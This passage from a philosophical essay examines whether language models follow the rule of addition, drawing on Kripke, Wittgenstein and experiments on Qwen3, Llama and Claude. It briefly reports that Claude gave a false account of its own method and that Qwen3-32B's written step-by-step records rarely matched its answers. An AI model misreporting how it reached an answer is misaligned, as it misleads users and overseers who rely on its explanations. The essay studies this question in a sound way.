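A model that relied entirely on this method would be rather like Owen, because its wrong answers would be as regular as its right ones. So the documented heuristics very nearly encode addition for small numbers, but for long numbers they encode something that only resembles it.

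### When someone supplies the rule

A model that adds by heuristics might do better if someone told it the rule, and Barman and colleagues tried this. They argue from Kripke that success on any finite set of test questions leaves open which rule a model has, even when the questions differ from its training data, because the results only add more cases to a finite record. They think we should instead test whether a model can form a general procedure and go on applying it.

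Their procedure for addition works on two numbers, a carry and a string of answer digits, which is empty at first. At each step, the model should:

1. add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry
2. write the last digit of that total in front of the answer so far
3. keep the new carry, and remove the last digit from both numbers

For 95 + 17, the first step gives 5 + 7 = 12, so the answer so far is "2" and the carry is 1. The second gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the answer so far is "12" and the carry is 1. No digits remain, so the carry goes in front, which makes 112. The prompt contained the whole procedure and an instruction to record every step.

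Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 out of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to none. The records were much worse than the answers. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the procedure. (An appendix to the paper reports no correct execution at all, even under more lenient marking, so 24 may be too high.)

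When Qwen3-32B added 55900 and 40560, for instance, it removed the digits correctly but wrote a 0 in front of the answer at every step. Its written steps led to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Of its 594 correct answers on sums of up to 50 digits, only 28 matched the result of its written steps. About half of its carries were right, and it could have done as well by always writing 0. Claude gave a false account of its method after answering, whereas Qwen3-32B wrote out a method before answering but did not rely on it.

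The record still helped the model, even though the calculation in it was wrong. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 39% of the sums right when it had the procedure, 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it planned its own step-by-step working. One possible explanation is that the record repeats both numbers, each time one digit shorter, and the model did this part correctly more than 99.9% of the time. That might help it line up the columns.

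Another of their experiments tested separately whether models could state a formula and whether they could apply it. The models were given a word problem about a woman who sells eggs, and had to express her income as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. They then applied their own formula to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B gave a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with the original quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. The formulas were no worse with the larger numbers, so the additional errors came from the arithmetic.

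Wittgenstein's regress makes these results less surprising. A rule stated in words guides only someone who can already apply the words. The prompt included an instruction to keep the new carry, but nothing in it could give Qwen3-32B the ability to work out that carry.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, test a model for the rule of addition without giving it the rule. They check whether it gives the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, whether it can still add when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits, and how its accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, reports that models good at ordinary addition did badly with new symbols or gave different answers when the numbers were swapped.

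The tests are a good idea because the rule for addition doesn't depend on the shapes of the digits or the order of the numbers. But a fallible adder would sometimes fail them. Someone who gets one sum in ten wrong, at random, will give different answers to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* nearly a fifth of the time. And most people would struggle to add with ten symbols they had only just seen. Disagreement between the two orders is evidence against rule-following only if it is more frequent or more regular than random slips would make it.

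### What failures show

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested stronger models than Qwen3-32B and the Llama models. These were among the best in 2025, but they also did worse as the numbers got longer, though not at a steady rate. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The model either misaligned the columns by shifting one of the numbers sideways, or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when two digits added up to 9 or not carrying when they added up to 10.

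Barman and colleagues tested certain models under certain conditions, so their results don't show the limits of the technology. Companies have released much stronger models since, and a model that can run a program doesn't have to do long sums itself, just as Ruth can use a calculator. Written working also probably helps more than Barman and colleagues measured, because they had switched off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers.

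But even if a model does fail on long sums, people do too, and we don't conclude that they never learned to add. Chomsky would say that Leila's memory limits her performance but not her competence. A defender of the model can say the same, provided there is some way to tell a limit on performance from the lack of a rule.

We can check whether a model's failures fit the pattern expected of an adder that has the rule but slips in each column with the same small probability. If such an adder gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, because these have seven times as many columns. Qwen3-32B got 39%, so a constant rate of slips would account for most of its decline. It would not account for the decline of Llama-3.1-70B from 82% to zero, because a constant rate would have left it with about 25% at 35 digits. *AI-rithmetic* found that mistakes with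 borderline carries were largely what we would expect if each such carry gave the models an independent chance to go wrong.

Other models failed differently. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on sums with up to 15 digits. It got 94% of new sums of those lengths right, but only 0.1% of sums with one or two more digits. A constant rate of slips couldn't produce such a drop. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to get worse gradually as sums get longer, for lack of memory or precision, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the system doesn't have the rule. We can apply this test without first deciding what the system means by "+".

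A model's accuracy can collapse on longer sums for more than one reason. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, got none of its sums right when they were one or two digits longer than those it was trained on. Barman and colleagues then trained it with labels marking each digit's column, and it got 73% of them right. The labels contain no information about carrying, so they may have removed an obstacle to using a method the model had already learned. Barman and colleagues instead see the labels as structure that the examples had not supplied. They admit that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent a long number from the ability to add it.

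They also say that the problem of plus and quus predicts the collapse. This seems to me a mistake. Kripke's argument applies to Ruth just as much as to a language model, and it doesn't predict how often either will answer correctly.

Feucht and colleagues separate slips from missing ability more directly, by looking inside the model when it fails. Llama-3.1-8B often gives the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When they moved its internal activity from these questions into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total (30 for this example) 63% of the time. So it had often added correctly and gone wrong in converting the total into a month. This gives us an independent reason to place the mistake outside the part that adds, which we lacked for Saul's forgotten carry. The method gives us no such reason when a long sum goes wrong in the adding itself.

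### What successes show

It is no safer to infer from correct answers that a model has the rule. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that correct output is not evidence that a model applied a rule, and cites work on visual puzzles in which models produced the right final pattern but often got the intermediate steps wrong. Barman and colleagues found something similar when they gave models an explicit rule and asked yes-or-no questions about geometry. One model, OLMo-2-32B, answered 57% of the questions correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 18%. Guessing would get half of them right, so its answers are very weak evidence that it applied the rule.

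Sums are harder to guess. *Semantic Deception* (2025) treats adding two five-digit numbers, with no distracting context, as a simple task for leading models. There are 8.1 billion such pairs, so a model that gets nearly all of a random sample right is not retrieving memorized answers. It must have a general method that handles carries, or most of its answers would be wrong. It is therefore too strong to call this success "not evidence". It is good evidence that the model has a method that agrees with addition over that range, but it is not evidence that the method is the one taught in school or that it would still agree with addition beyond the range.

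Likewise, the faulty records show that Qwen3-32B usually did not carry out the procedure in the prompt, but they do not show that it wasn't adding, since there is more than one way to follow the rule for addition. If Ruth worked out 96460 in her head while scribbling nonsense in the columns to please her teacher, she would still have added. Barman and colleagues' test measures whether a model can follow the rule "carry out these steps", and is weaker evidence of whether it follows the rule for addition.

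### What "this state encodes addition" can mean

When researchers say that a state of a model encodes a rule, they may be making any of four claims:

- The state *causes* conforming behaviour. With it, the model does what the rule requires, and without it, the model doesn't.
- The state *has the rule's structure*. Its parts combine in the way the rule says that things should combine.
- The state *represents* the rule. It stands for the rule, as a sentence or a formula might.
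- The state *guides* the model by the rule. The model gives its answer because the rule calls for it.

The evidence for the causal claim is strong. Switching off 28 neurons destroys most of Llama-3.1-8B's ability to add, and replacing one feature changes the year Claude gives from 1995 to 1998. But this evidence covers only the models and numbers the researchers tested, and it doesn't determine which answers are correct. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the remaining features caused Claude to answer 98, and we count that as an error only because we know the sum.

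Whether these states have the rule's structure depends on whether we mean the structure of addition itself or that of the school method. There is good evidence that they share the structure of addition over a limited range, because the positions of 36 and 59 on Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix combine to give the position of 95. There is much less evidence for the school method. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan could read off the sum of each column, and signs of a carry, from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but researchers can often extract information from a network that the network itself doesn't use. In a related result, Barman and colleagues used a special kind of training to make the last digit of a sum readable by probes inside a small model 85% of the time, up from 13%, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

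Most of the evidence about representation concerns numbers, not rules. Claude has features that stand for "near 36" and "ends in 6", but the researchers did not find one that stands for the rule of addition. How much this matters depends on what counts as representing something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing is simply carrying information, then even a model that has memorised its answers can represent things. By that standard the 28 neurons represent addition, but so would a printed table of sums. A more demanding standard would require that the model can use the state for other purposes, such as explaining the rule or criticising someone else's sum. Claude explains carrying correctly, so it must have some state that lets it do so. But the researchers found no sign that this state helped to produce 95, so as far as we know, separate parts of the model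 do the adding and the explaining.

The evidence is weakest for guidance. When the model gives a one-word answer, no one has found that the method it would cite plays any part. A model that writes out the columns and relies on its own carries would be a better candidate. We could test this by changing a single carry in the written working and seeing whether the later digits change to match, or whether the model corrects the error. Qwen3-32B would probably fail, since so few of its answers agreed with its records. If a model passed, its answers would at least depend on the steps it cites, and the procedure would explain them in the thin sense that Boghossian allows for calculators. This would not settle whether the procedure was also the model's *reason* for its answers, because Wittgenstein's pupil might likewise write "after 1000, add 4" in the margin and rely on it when he writes 1004.
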